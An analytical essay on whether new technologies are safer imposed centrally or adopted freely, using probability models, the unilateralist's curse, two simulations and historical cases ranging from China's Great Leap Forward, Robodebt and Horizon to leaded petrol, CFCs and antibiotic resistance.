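If the harm is contained, the expected number of regions harmed is the same either way, as it was with the provinces. But harm often grows faster than the number of places it affects. When one region's hospitals or farms fail, the other nineteen can help, but if all twenty fail together, nobody inside the country can. Suppose damage rises with the square of the number of regions affected, so that twenty failures are 400 times as bad as one. Expected damage is then 40 if the centre chooses for every region and 5.8 if the regions choose independently.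 So when harm is contained, distributed control does better, provided that the centre is no more accurate than the regions. A centre that made half as many mistakes would halve the average harm, but would still carry a 5% risk of a national disaster.

If the harm spreads, as with a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, the comparison reverses, and the 88% in the table is the chance of a disaster. The centre is no wiser than any region, but it does better because it makes one decision instead of twenty.

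A government can get this benefit with a veto alone. Suppose it can only forbid the technology and has a 10% chance of wrongly letting it through, after which each region still makes its own choice. If harm is contained, the expected number of regions harmed falls to 0.2. If harm spreads, the chance of disaster is 8.8%, slightly below the mandate's 10%. A veto therefore prevents harm at least as well as a mandate in both cases, though it still blocks some good technologies.

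### Learning from the first adopters

Independent judgement is only one possible advantage of distributed adoption. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of containing a hidden defect, which is the same everywhere. All twenty regions trust the technology and intend to adopt it, so their choices are not independent. If the government makes them adopt it on the same day, there is a 10% chance that all twenty will be harmed, so the expected number harmed is 2.

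Now suppose the regions adopt one at a time. If the defect exists, there is a one-half chance after each adoption that someone notices it. If someone notices, no more regions adopt. The defect is therefore certain to harm the first region, and harms the second with probability ½, the third with probability ¼, and so on, for an expected total of almost exactly 2 regions. Because the defect exists only 10% of the time, the overall expected number harmed is about 0.2, a tenth of the figure for simultaneous adoption.

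All of this improvement comes from learning. The chance that at least one region suffers is still 10%, because the first adopter has nobody to learn from. Later regions avoid the harm only if it appears quickly, news of it reaches them, and they are willing to stop. If the chance of noticing is only 5% after each adoption, the expected number of regions harmed rises to about 1.3. German foresters were in a still worse position, because the damage became clear only with the second crop of spruce, after many decades.

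A central authority could get the same protection by introducing the technology one region at a time and stopping at the first sign of trouble. Twenty regions that choose freely but all adopt in the same month would get none. Distribution helps here mainly because people who choose for themselves tend to move at different speeds, whereas a government has to plan the delay and then tolerate criticism for being slow. Delay also has a drawback when the technology works, since the last region waits longest for the benefits. And if a single adoption is enough to harm everyone, the other regions learn of the danger too late to avoid it.

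### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the best-known analysis of actions that one party can take but that affect everyone. In one of its examples, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The paper compares this to an auction, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins and so has probably paid too much.

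In their model, an action has an unknown true value V. Each of N agents makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each agent has a chance p of thinking it positive, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the formula for a polyarchy, extended from two members to N. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would then act mistakenly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with twenty, about 97%.

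The model makes several assumptions:

- every agent wants what is best for everyone
- the agents' errors are independent and not biased in either direction
- the action is worth the same whoever takes it
- one agent is enough to bring it about
- agents rely on their own estimates and ignore what others have decided

Under these assumptions, the curse arises even if no agent is selfish or reckless. If all the agents made the same errors, adding more agents would not raise the chance that someone acts, but if one acted, they all would. How strongly errors are correlated in practice, including between AI models, therefore affects both how often mistakes happen and how large they are.

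The curse applies to blocking as well as acting. If any one of several parties can stop a project, worthwhile projects will be stopped too often, because the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, each of which can veto a resolution. A technology that needs licences from twenty separate agencies has the same problem. Adding vetoes makes a technology safer, but it also blocks more worthwhile projects.

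"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people should be less ready to act alone when any one of them could take the action, and suggests three ways to follow it. The agents can share their information and reasoning, although they may still disagree and sharing is sometimes dangerous. They can also correct for the curse privately, by each estimating what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, since only then does the agent's own decision make a difference. In a version of the model where actions are worth zero on average, each agent should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. Finally, agents can keep their opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. With five agents and an action whose true value is −1, the chance that it is taken by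 mistake is 58% if each can act alone but only 3% if a majority must agree.

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the 58% to 16%, according to Bostrom and colleagues. Height doesn't improve judgement, so this reduction shows how much of the benefit of central control over harm that spreads comes from having fewer people who can act alone. A majority vote does better because it also uses everybody's information.

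Scientists have followed something like this principle. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar broadly agreed on guidelines.

### Is acting alone usually harmful?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle, since much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, goes further. It lists mavericks such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress.

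The list weakens the theory less than it seems to. People remember successful rebels more readily than failed ones, and some failures did great damage. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a few rabbits in Australia for sport, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Schindler and Tubman also opposed authorities who were not trying to serve the common good, so their situations don't match the model. However, the essay is right that the model describes only one pressure on behaviour. If people in a field are already too timid, telling them to defer more will make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues agree, but suspect that modern science, which rewards being first, is no longer biased much towards timidity.

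*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the theory but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, because many later stages exist to catch those side effects. In the terms used above, the chemist belongs to a polyarchy of inventors, but the drug must pass a hierarchy of tests before it reaches patients. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for very unlikely but extreme disasters, badly regulated areas, and new technologies, where society has no such protection. He placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups. This seems the most useful way to apply the theory, because it replaces a general suspicion of acting alone with a check on what would stop a mistake after someone has made it.

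Deference could also do harm more slowly. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) models a group whose members want each other's approval and must decide whether to maintain their ability to judge established practice for themselves. Maintaining it means questioning procedures that still seem to work, which colleagues may take for disloyalty. If too few people do this, there may be nobody who can work out what has gone wrong when conditions change. Bostrom and colleagues want people to keep thinking independently even while they comply, but if this model is right, such thinking may not survive unless the group actively welcomes it.

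### Two simulations of central coordination

The models so far treat each decision as a yes or no. Central authorities often claim a different advantage, that they can coordinate people who would otherwise get in each other's way. Two simulations test this claim, and their results on robustness conflict.

In Veetil's simulation, numbered agents start in random order along a line and must be sorted. In the central version, every agent reports its number to a coordinator, who sorts them all in one step. In the decentralised version, randomly chosen neighbours compare numbers over 1,000 steps and swap places if they seem out of order. In both versions an agent sometimes reports a random number instead of its own. Veetil ran each version 10,000 times at each of many error rates.

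The central coordinator was much faster, but its final order was worse on average and varied more in quality from run to run. If agent 3 claims to be agent 5, the coordinator puts it in position 5. The real agent 5 then has to go elsewhere, perhaps to position 7, which displaces agent 7. One false report can therefore move many agents who told the truth. When neighbours swap places instead, a false report causes little more than one wrong swap. Veetil concludes that central coordination suits urgent tasks, such as fighting fires, and tasks where people can report accurately.

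The comparison is somewhat unfair to central control because the coordinator hears from each agent only once and never checks, while the neighbours get many chances to correct earlier mistakes. A coordinator who asked twice would do better, though more slowly. Veetil also suspects that market prices, which speed up decentralised coordination, spread errors further, so real markets may be less robust than his model of neighbours on a line.

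In the other simulation, central control works better than distributed control when parts fail. *Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) modelled a simple octopus-inspired creature made of a row of suckers joined by springs. A wave of contraction passes along the springs automatically, and the creature moves forward only if the suckers grip the ground at the right moments. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, in this case the creature's speed. In the distributed version, each sucker learned for itself and could sense only the springs next to it. In the fully central version, a single controller received signals from every spring and directed every sucker.

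With twelve suckers, the central controller moved the creature about 17% faster than suckers that each learned their own rule, and about 30% faster than suckers that shared one rule. Gagliardi and Seminara then made one randomly chosen sucker at a time grip or let go at random. This slowed the creature by less than 10% under central control and by about 20% under distributed control. A controller that responds to the whole body can probably adjust the other suckers when one malfunctions, which a sucker that senses only its neighbours cannot do.

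Central control required far more computation. The controller had to learn a value for every combination of spring states and sucker actions, about ten million in all, and training failed with more than fifteen suckers. Splitting the body between two controllers reduced this to about 2,000 values each, with almost no loss of speed. The two-controller arrangement was also the most robust when the head sucker failed, which was the most damaging single failure. Its speed fell by less than 20%, compared with 60% for fully distributed control.

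The two results are compatible because the simulations involve different kinds of failure. Veetil's coordinator receives false information and acts on it everywhere. Gagliardi and Seminara's controller receives accurate but crude information about the springs and has to work around a faulty sucker. A central authority may therefore cope well with a broken power station but badly with false reports from its own officials. Neither simulation includes a failure of the controller itself, the danger that most worries critics of mandates.

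## What has happened when technologies were imposed from above?

In the worst cases on record, the authority in charge was at fault. People close to the harm usually noticed it early, and a main question in each case is why what they knew had so little effect.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government set out to make China an industrial power within a few years. It merged collective farms into huge communes and made peasants plant seedlings much closer together and plough far deeper than usual, partly on theories borrowed from Soviet agronomy. The government also set tens of millions of people to smelting iron in backyard furnaces. Much of the metal was useless, and the furnaces took workers away from the autumn harvest. Local officials competed to report record crops. At the end of 1958 the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, nearly twice its later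 estimate of about 200 million.

By then the state controlled food from field to kitchen. Around November each year, it took grain from the communes to feed the cities, fill reserves and pay for imported industrial equipment. Communal kitchens fed the peasants from what was left. Peasants could not store their own grain or move elsewhere, so if the harvest failed they had only the state to rely on. Output fell in 1959, the government took too much grain that autumn, and deaths peaked in the spring of 1960, after villages had run out of food. Estimates of the death toll between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

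Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that the usual explanation, a fall in output combined with heavy procurement, is not enough to account for the famine. They calculate that even after procurement the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. In the famine years, but not in other years, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person.

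They attribute the pattern to how the state set its quotas. It fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose, for illustration, that planners mean to leave every peasant with 160 kg of grain. A fertile region expected to grow 300 kg per person has a quota of 140 kg, and a poor region expected to grow 200 kg has a quota of 40 kg. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the fertile region grows 240 kg per person and keeps 100, while the poor region grows 160 and keeps 120. If people need 105 kg to survive, those in the fertile region starve, even though two regions with equal populations would have enough grain between them to feed everyone.

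Officials had falsified the harvest figures, so Meng and colleagues estimated output from the weather, the suitability of the land and other data not known to have been manipulated. They had no county death rates, so they used the 1990 count of survivors born around the famine instead. Deaths were higher where output fell further short of what planners would have expected, even after allowing for how zealously each province pursued the Great Leap Forward. By their rough calculation, the quota system explains 32 to 43% of the deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16% to political radicalism.

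These are correlations, and other causes account for a large share of the deaths. They do show that a rigid rule can kill on a huge scale even if nobody exaggerates harvests. But the state used similar quotas throughout the 1950s and 1960s, and only one famine on this scale followed. The quotas became deadly when output collapsed, and the Leap's own policies partly caused that collapse. Inflated reports probably made things worse too, since planners based each target on earlier harvests.

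Peasants and local officials must have seen the hunger. The central government was slow to learn of it because communications were poor and reporting bad news was politically dangerous. When grain ran short, some officials launched campaigns against peasants they accused of hiding it. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao, who removed him from office and continued the policy. The government changed course only in early 1961, about eighteen months later, when it began to import grain in large quantities. It later blamed local leaders for exaggerating their harvests, although its treatment of Peng had given them little reason to report honestly.

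### Robodebt

Before the Robodebt scheme began, Australia's government had better sources of information than Mao's. In June 2014, officials in the Department of Human Services described the idea in an internal memo that did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice, and in November its lawyers warned that the scheme's income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But in January 2015 the Human Services minister, Marise Payne, received a brief that raised a possible need to change the law.

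Once the scheme was running, warnings also came from outside. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite many tribunal rulings against income averaging and several inquiries by oversight agencies. The remedies in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) suggest how this was possible. The commission recommended that the tribunal publish its significant first-instance social security decisions and that departments bring such decisions to the attention of senior officials. Without these steps, a recipient could win a case and have a debt cancelled while thousands of others kept paying debts calculated in the same way. The commission also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and that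 managers respond to feedback from frontline staff.

The scheme therefore had most of the checks that China lacked, and they still failed for years. The Australian Government, by then under a different party, blamed its predecessor's ministers but accepted that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before a court did. Each check dealt with one case or one question of law at a time, while the scheme sent notices in bulk. Many recipients were also unable to challenge their notices. Community Legal Centres Australia says that some could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, and that the file markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed.

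The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in debts but did not collect all of it. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. After the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, the government agreed to cancel or refund every debt based on averaging. AAP, an Australian news agency, reports that some people affected went without food or died by suicide. It puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the debts raised.

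One announcement stopped the letters, but repairing the damage has taken far longer than the scheme lasted and is still under way. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers running the settlement expect to start paying people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028, more than thirteen years after the first legal warning.

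### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran a post office alongside a shop. They could not choose other accounting software, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, many paid from their savings. The Post Office could also prosecute them itself. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters and staff of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

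Subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls from the start, and Fujitsu's engineers kept records of bugs, but the helpline told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. From 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could also rely on a legal presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters without access to the system's records could rarely produce that evidence. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu expert had failed to disclose known bugs to the courts. The Post Office mostly stopped prosecuting, but it did not tell the people already convicted about the warning.

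Correction came mainly from the victims. *Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published seven of their stories in 2009, and in 2019 a group of more than 500 won a High Court ruling that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, 25 years after the rollout began. Sir Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could produce false data, while the Post Office maintained that it was always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress.

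Complaints about Horizon and Robodebt did so little partly because both systems gave the authority a reason to distrust whoever complained. If a subpostmaster's accounts did not balance, or a welfare recipient's reported income did not match the average, the authority took the discrepancy as evidence against that person. Many similar complaints should have cast doubt on the software, but officials who dealt with them separately could treat each one as a case of dishonesty. The systems were also compulsory, which made this worse because, as with the German forests, there was no alternative to compare them with.

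### Amazon's coding agent

Amazon's promotion of its coding agent, Kiro, is a more recent and much less clear case. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo of November 2025 in which two senior vice presidents called Kiro "our recommended AI-native development tool". They wrote that Amazon would keep supporting the tools its engineers already used but did not plan to support more from other companies. One account says Amazon made Kiro mandatory before its online shop failed repeatedly in March 2026, but the evidence supports a weaker claim.

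Amazon's other rules favored Kiro more strongly than the memo did. A month before the memo, Amazon had marked OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, "Do Not Use." Engineers also needed formal approval to use outside AI tools on production code, the code that runs live services, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. These rules gave engineers who wanted an AI agent for live code a strong reason to choose Kiro, but the memo recommending Kiro did not order anyone to use an agent.

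Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or accessing their accounts for about six hours. The *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document that Amazon had prepared for a meeting about the problem. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, one of the two executives behind the Kiro memo, wrote in a note that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI.

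Amazon disputes the connection. It says that the incidents were unrelated to each other, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says the cause "was unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with this account unless the company means that people also follow bad advice from other sources. It blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

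Nobody has shown that the preference for Kiro caused any of these failures. The draft document traced the pattern back to the third quarter, before the November memo, which is some evidence against it. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, describes the whole sequence and makes no causal claim. He worries that engineers who let AI write code will understand less of their own systems, and so take longer to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, even if failures become no more common. If he is right, pushing a whole company towards coding agents would make errors harder to correct, but nobody has yet run the study he proposes to test this.

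Amazon's policy on tools was at least easy to reverse. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that engineers complained, and Amazon later gave them access to Codex and Anthropic's Claude. Unlike the people pursued under Robodebt, the engineers could also have left.

### Hospitals and family doctors

Nobody knows what would have happened in any of these cases without the mandate. British health care offers a partial comparison, because the same service introduced computers in two different ways.

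Family doctors in Britain mostly work in small practices that they own. From the early 1980s some practices bought their own computers, and a few doctors wrote their own software. Suppliers competed, and at one point two companies gave practices free machines in exchange for anonymised patient data. From around 1990 the government paid part of the cost, and it later set minimum standards for the software. More than nine in ten practices had computers by the mid-1990s. Tim Benson, a health software specialist, pointed out in the *British Medical Journal* in 2002 that hospital doctors still worked largely on paper.

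In the same year the government launched the National Programme for IT to give every patient in England an electronic record. Ministers and officials divided the country into five regions and signed contracts worth about £6 billion with a few suppliers. Hospitals had little say in what they would receive. Suppliers fell years behind, and two of the main ones left. In 2006 a group of 23 computer scientists called for an independent review, but the government continued until 2011, when it announced that it would dismantle the programme. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, concluded that year that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records had not been value for money.

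The comparison favours local choice, but less decisively than it first appears. A hospital has dozens of departments that need to share information, whereas a practice may have five doctors who can easily agree on a system. Benson himself argued that this difference in complexity mattered, along with family doctors' better incentives. Practices also bought systems that could not exchange records, so for years, when patients moved house, their notes were transferred on paper. Parts of the national programme did work, including a broadband network and digital X-ray images.

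Family doctors also had central help when they computerised. The government subsidised their systems and set standards but let practices choose the product, so a bad system could lose customers one practice at a time. Hospitals would probably have found computerising harder than the practices did, but a similar arrangement would have let some of them discover the problems before the whole country had signed up.

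### Size or central control?

The national programme was also enormous, and enormous projects tend to go wrong whoever runs them. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, uses Flyvbjerg's data on more than 16,000 large projects. Only 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 120% for nuclear power stations and 73% for IT projects, but 13% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms.

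The differences between types of project are more useful here than the overall failure rate. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders get plenty of practice, and a fault in one panel does little harm. A nuclear power station produces nothing until it is nearly complete, and a builder may finish only a few in a career. This comparison supports Collingridge's argument against large, inflexible units. It is much weaker evidence about who should be in charge, because a government or a private company can undertake either type of project.

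An earlier study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, from 2004, looked at ownership more directly. Across 258 transport projects, costs rose with every year that a project took. Larger bridges and tunnels had larger percentage overruns, but roads and railways showed no such pattern. Ordinary public projects did no worse than private ones, which cast doubt on the common claim that public ownership is the problem. State-owned companies did particularly badly in a small sample of bridges and tunnels, which the researchers attributed to weak accountability.

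These data don't distinguish mandated projects from those whose results people could refuse. They also measure overruns against forecasts, so they show how optimistic planners were, not how much harm the projects did. Horizon, for example, could have finished on budget and still done harm. The data do suggest that some of the failures critics blame on central control happen because projects are large and indivisible. Central authorities are still partly responsible because, as Scott observed, projects on that scale usually need them.

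### Smallpox

The strongest counter-example to the failures is the eradication of smallpox. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, the disease infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Independent national programmes would probably not have managed this, because any country that still had the virus could reinfect the others. Theory favours central control when harm spreads in this way.

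The WHO coordinated the campaign, supplied advisers and helped to secure vaccine, but it could not order countries to vaccinate. National governments did most of the work and sometimes made vaccination compulsory. Some tasks were well suited to central organisation. For example, laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested the potency of vaccine from many producers, which a village doctor could not have done, and health workers everywhere reported cases in a common system.

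The method that eventually eradicated smallpox came from people working in the field. The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that, so he used radio reports from missionaries to locate cases and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreak stopped. Campaign leaders spread the approach to other countries, and it became essential in India, where smallpox had persisted despite years of mass vaccination. Indian health workers adapted it by searching from house to house and rewarding anyone who reported a case.

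The campaign therefore depended heavily on local adaptation, but its leaders deserve credit for noticing a better method and abandoning their own. Smallpox made this easier because it produces an obvious rash within about two weeks of infection, so failed containment showed up quickly and officials could not hide it for long. The virus also had no animal host, and one vaccination gave years of protection.

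The compulsion used to eradicate smallpox did harm, even though eradication has prevented millions of deaths, as defenders can point out. The historian Paul Greenough has documented vaccinators in South Asia who broke into homes in the campaign's final years and vaccinated people by force. He argued that such methods could leave people distrustful of later health campaigns, a harm that the count of smallpox cases doesn't include.

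### What famous failures leave out

These cases show that mandates can do great harm, but not how often mandates fail. People remember the Great Leap Forward and Horizon because they were disasters. Few people outside road safety know that in 1970 the Australian state of Victoria became the first place in the world to make drivers wear seat belts, and that road deaths fell. To compare failure rates, a researcher would need a list of all the technologies that governments imposed, including the little-known successes, and a similar list of those that people adopted freely.

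The famous cases could be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a government imposes 200 technologies and 4 of them do serious harm, while people freely adopt another 200 and 10 do serious harm. All 4 of the government's failures lead to public inquiries, because each mandate left a responsible minister and a file of documents. Only 2 of the other 10 do, because there is nobody obvious to summon. The inquiries would then cover twice as many central failures as distributed ones, although free adoption had failed more than twice as often.

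The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because dictatorships can hide their failures. Estimates of the deaths in China's famine still differ by more than 28 million.

Adding up total harm avoids part of this problem, but a single disaster can dominate the total. Meng and colleagues report that about 70 million people died of famine in the twentieth century, more than 60% of them in economies without markets. This is strong evidence that famines under central planning have been unusually deadly, but weaker evidence that they have been unusually common, because China's famine alone accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the 70 million deaths.

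Comparisons within a single case are more reliable than a list of disasters. Chinese provinces under the same government suffered to different degrees, and the differences point to the quotas as a cause. These cases provide fairly good evidence of how an imposed mistake grows and why it lasts, but poor evidence of how likely a new mandate is to be a mistake. Victoria's seat belt law also suggests checking whether a technology had been tested before it was mandated. Drivers there had used seat belts voluntarily for years before the law required them.

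## What harm has come from technologies that spread freely?

Voluntary use was a good test of the seat belt. A faulty belt would have hurt the driver who chose to wear it, crashes would soon have exposed the fault, and a driver could stop wearing the belt without giving other drivers an advantage.

Free adoption is a much worse test of a technology when the costs fall on outsiders, because the people who choose it have little reason to give it up. The same is true when the harm is slow or scattered, because adopters see the benefit but rarely connect an illness with something they bought twenty years earlier. It is also true when adopters compete, because a cautious one may lose business to the rest, so even people who know about the harm keep using the technology.

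### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol made engines run better, as Michigan Public (2021) recounts. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924, dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery that staff called the "looney gas building" went to hospital and five died after convulsions, according to Gulf Times' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas century after first*.

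Several American cities and states banned leaded gasoline, and its makers suspended sales in 1925 while the US Surgeon General appointed a committee. The committee examined about 250 people over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might reveal slower damage and asked the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next forty years the companies that sold the lead additive paid for most of the research on its safety.

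A few companies decided to put lead in the petrol that millions of drivers bought. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey jointly owned the Ethyl Corporation, which controlled the additive. Engineers knew that alcohol also prevented engine knock, but a company could not earn patent royalties on alcohol. A refiner that left the lead out had to spend more on refining or sell weaker petrol. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered one refiner to stop disparaging Ethyl's product. By then about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

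Drivers could not correct the mistake themselves. Exhaust reached everyone, including children, so a driver who switched fuels hardly reduced their own exposure. Lead at these levels slightly lowers intelligence and raises blood pressure, but a doctor cannot tell whether petrol caused either effect in a particular patient, so researchers had to study whole populations. In the late 1970s, as American refiners cut back on lead, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third in four years.

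Regulation caused the cut, though partly as a side effect. To reduce smog, the US government set exhaust limits that most car makers met with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol less than twenty years before its worldwide end. Algeria, where the state owns the refineries, used up the last stocks in July 2021. Some of this delay had little to do with free choice, since Innospec, a chemical company that still made the additive, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

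The UN Environment Programme, which campaigned against leaded petrol for 19 years, estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year (*Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021). The money figure is fairly weak because it dates from 2010 (Africanews, 2021) and includes savings from lower crime, which researchers still dispute. But even if the true number of deaths were a tenth of the estimate, the total over decades would make leaded petrol one of the most harmful products ever sold.

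### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who discovered the lead additive, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators around 1930. CFCs replaced poisonous or flammable gases, so a family that bought a CFC refrigerator made its own kitchen safer. Manufacturers later put CFCs in aerosol sprays, foams and air conditioners.

The harm took place far above these customers, in the stratosphere. Air currents carry CFCs there, and ultraviolet light breaks them down, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding life from that same light. One refrigerator makes no detectable difference, and the damage appears decades after the purchase. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, before anyone had observed the damage. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) recall in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science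 and policy* that by the mid-1980s the loss was far worse than scientists had forecast. British researchers described the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985.

American shoppers voluntarily bought fewer aerosols after 1974, and the US government banned most of them in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. The chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. Substitutes would cost more, and manufacturers had no reason to buy them while their rivals could still use CFCs. DuPont resumed the work in 1986, when it began to expect international limits.

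Governments adopted those limits in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which every country has since ratified. Each country must cut its production and consumption on a timetable. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, which removes most of the advantage of staying out. Poorer countries have longer deadlines and receive help from a fund. Members agreed in November 2026 to provide $695 million for that fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty. The treaty resembles a veto because companies can choose their own substitutes.

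Recovery is slow because CFCs last so long. By 2025 the level of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way back to where it stood before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. A more recent estimate, in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), puts Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes to unusual weather. One scientist it quotes says the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had remained at their peak.

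The treaty also has gaps. Solomon and colleagues describe unexpected new emissions of several controlled chemicals. The treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, and *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) reports that about 3.6% of the amount produced for this purpose leaks, far more than the 0.5% in its reference case. If leaks continue at that rate, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

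CFCs, like leaded petrol, had a vast number of users but few makers. Both cases are therefore weaker evidence against distributed adoption, since a few companies had great influence over what everyone could buy. Having few makers also made the problem much easier to solve, because governments could regulate a few factories without inspecting hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Ozone policy moved faster than lead policy partly because independent scientists had studied the danger of CFCs, whereas the lead industry had dominated research on its own product.

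### Antibiotic resistance

Governments could close a CFC factory, but they cannot close antibiotic factories, because people need the drugs. Millions of doctors, patients and farmers make the decisions that matter, so there is no comparable single point of control.

An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria, but any resistant ones survive and multiply. They can then infect other people and pass resistance genes to other kinds of bacteria. Suppose a course of antibiotics for a mild infection is worth £20 to the patient but does £30 of harm through resistance, spread evenly over ten million people. The patient's own share of the harm is far less than a penny, so taking the drug is a sensible choice. If a million careful, well-informed patients make the same choice, they gain £20 million and cause £30 million of harm.

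Competition makes restraint harder. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics may lose the patient to a colleague who agrees, and a farmer who stops using them to speed the growth of healthy animals may fall behind neighbours who continue.

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* provides the most thorough estimate of deaths linked to antimicrobial resistance, combining 520 million records from 204 countries and territories. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have occurred if the same infections had been treatable with the usual drugs. Deaths associated with resistance also include people who might have died of the infection anyway. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections*, a review, gives the 2021 totals as 1.14 million attributable deaths and 4.71 million associated ones, and reports a forecast of 1.91 million attributable deaths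 a year by 2050 if policies do not change. The attributable figure is the better measure of harm from resistance, though it relies heavily on modelling in countries with little data.

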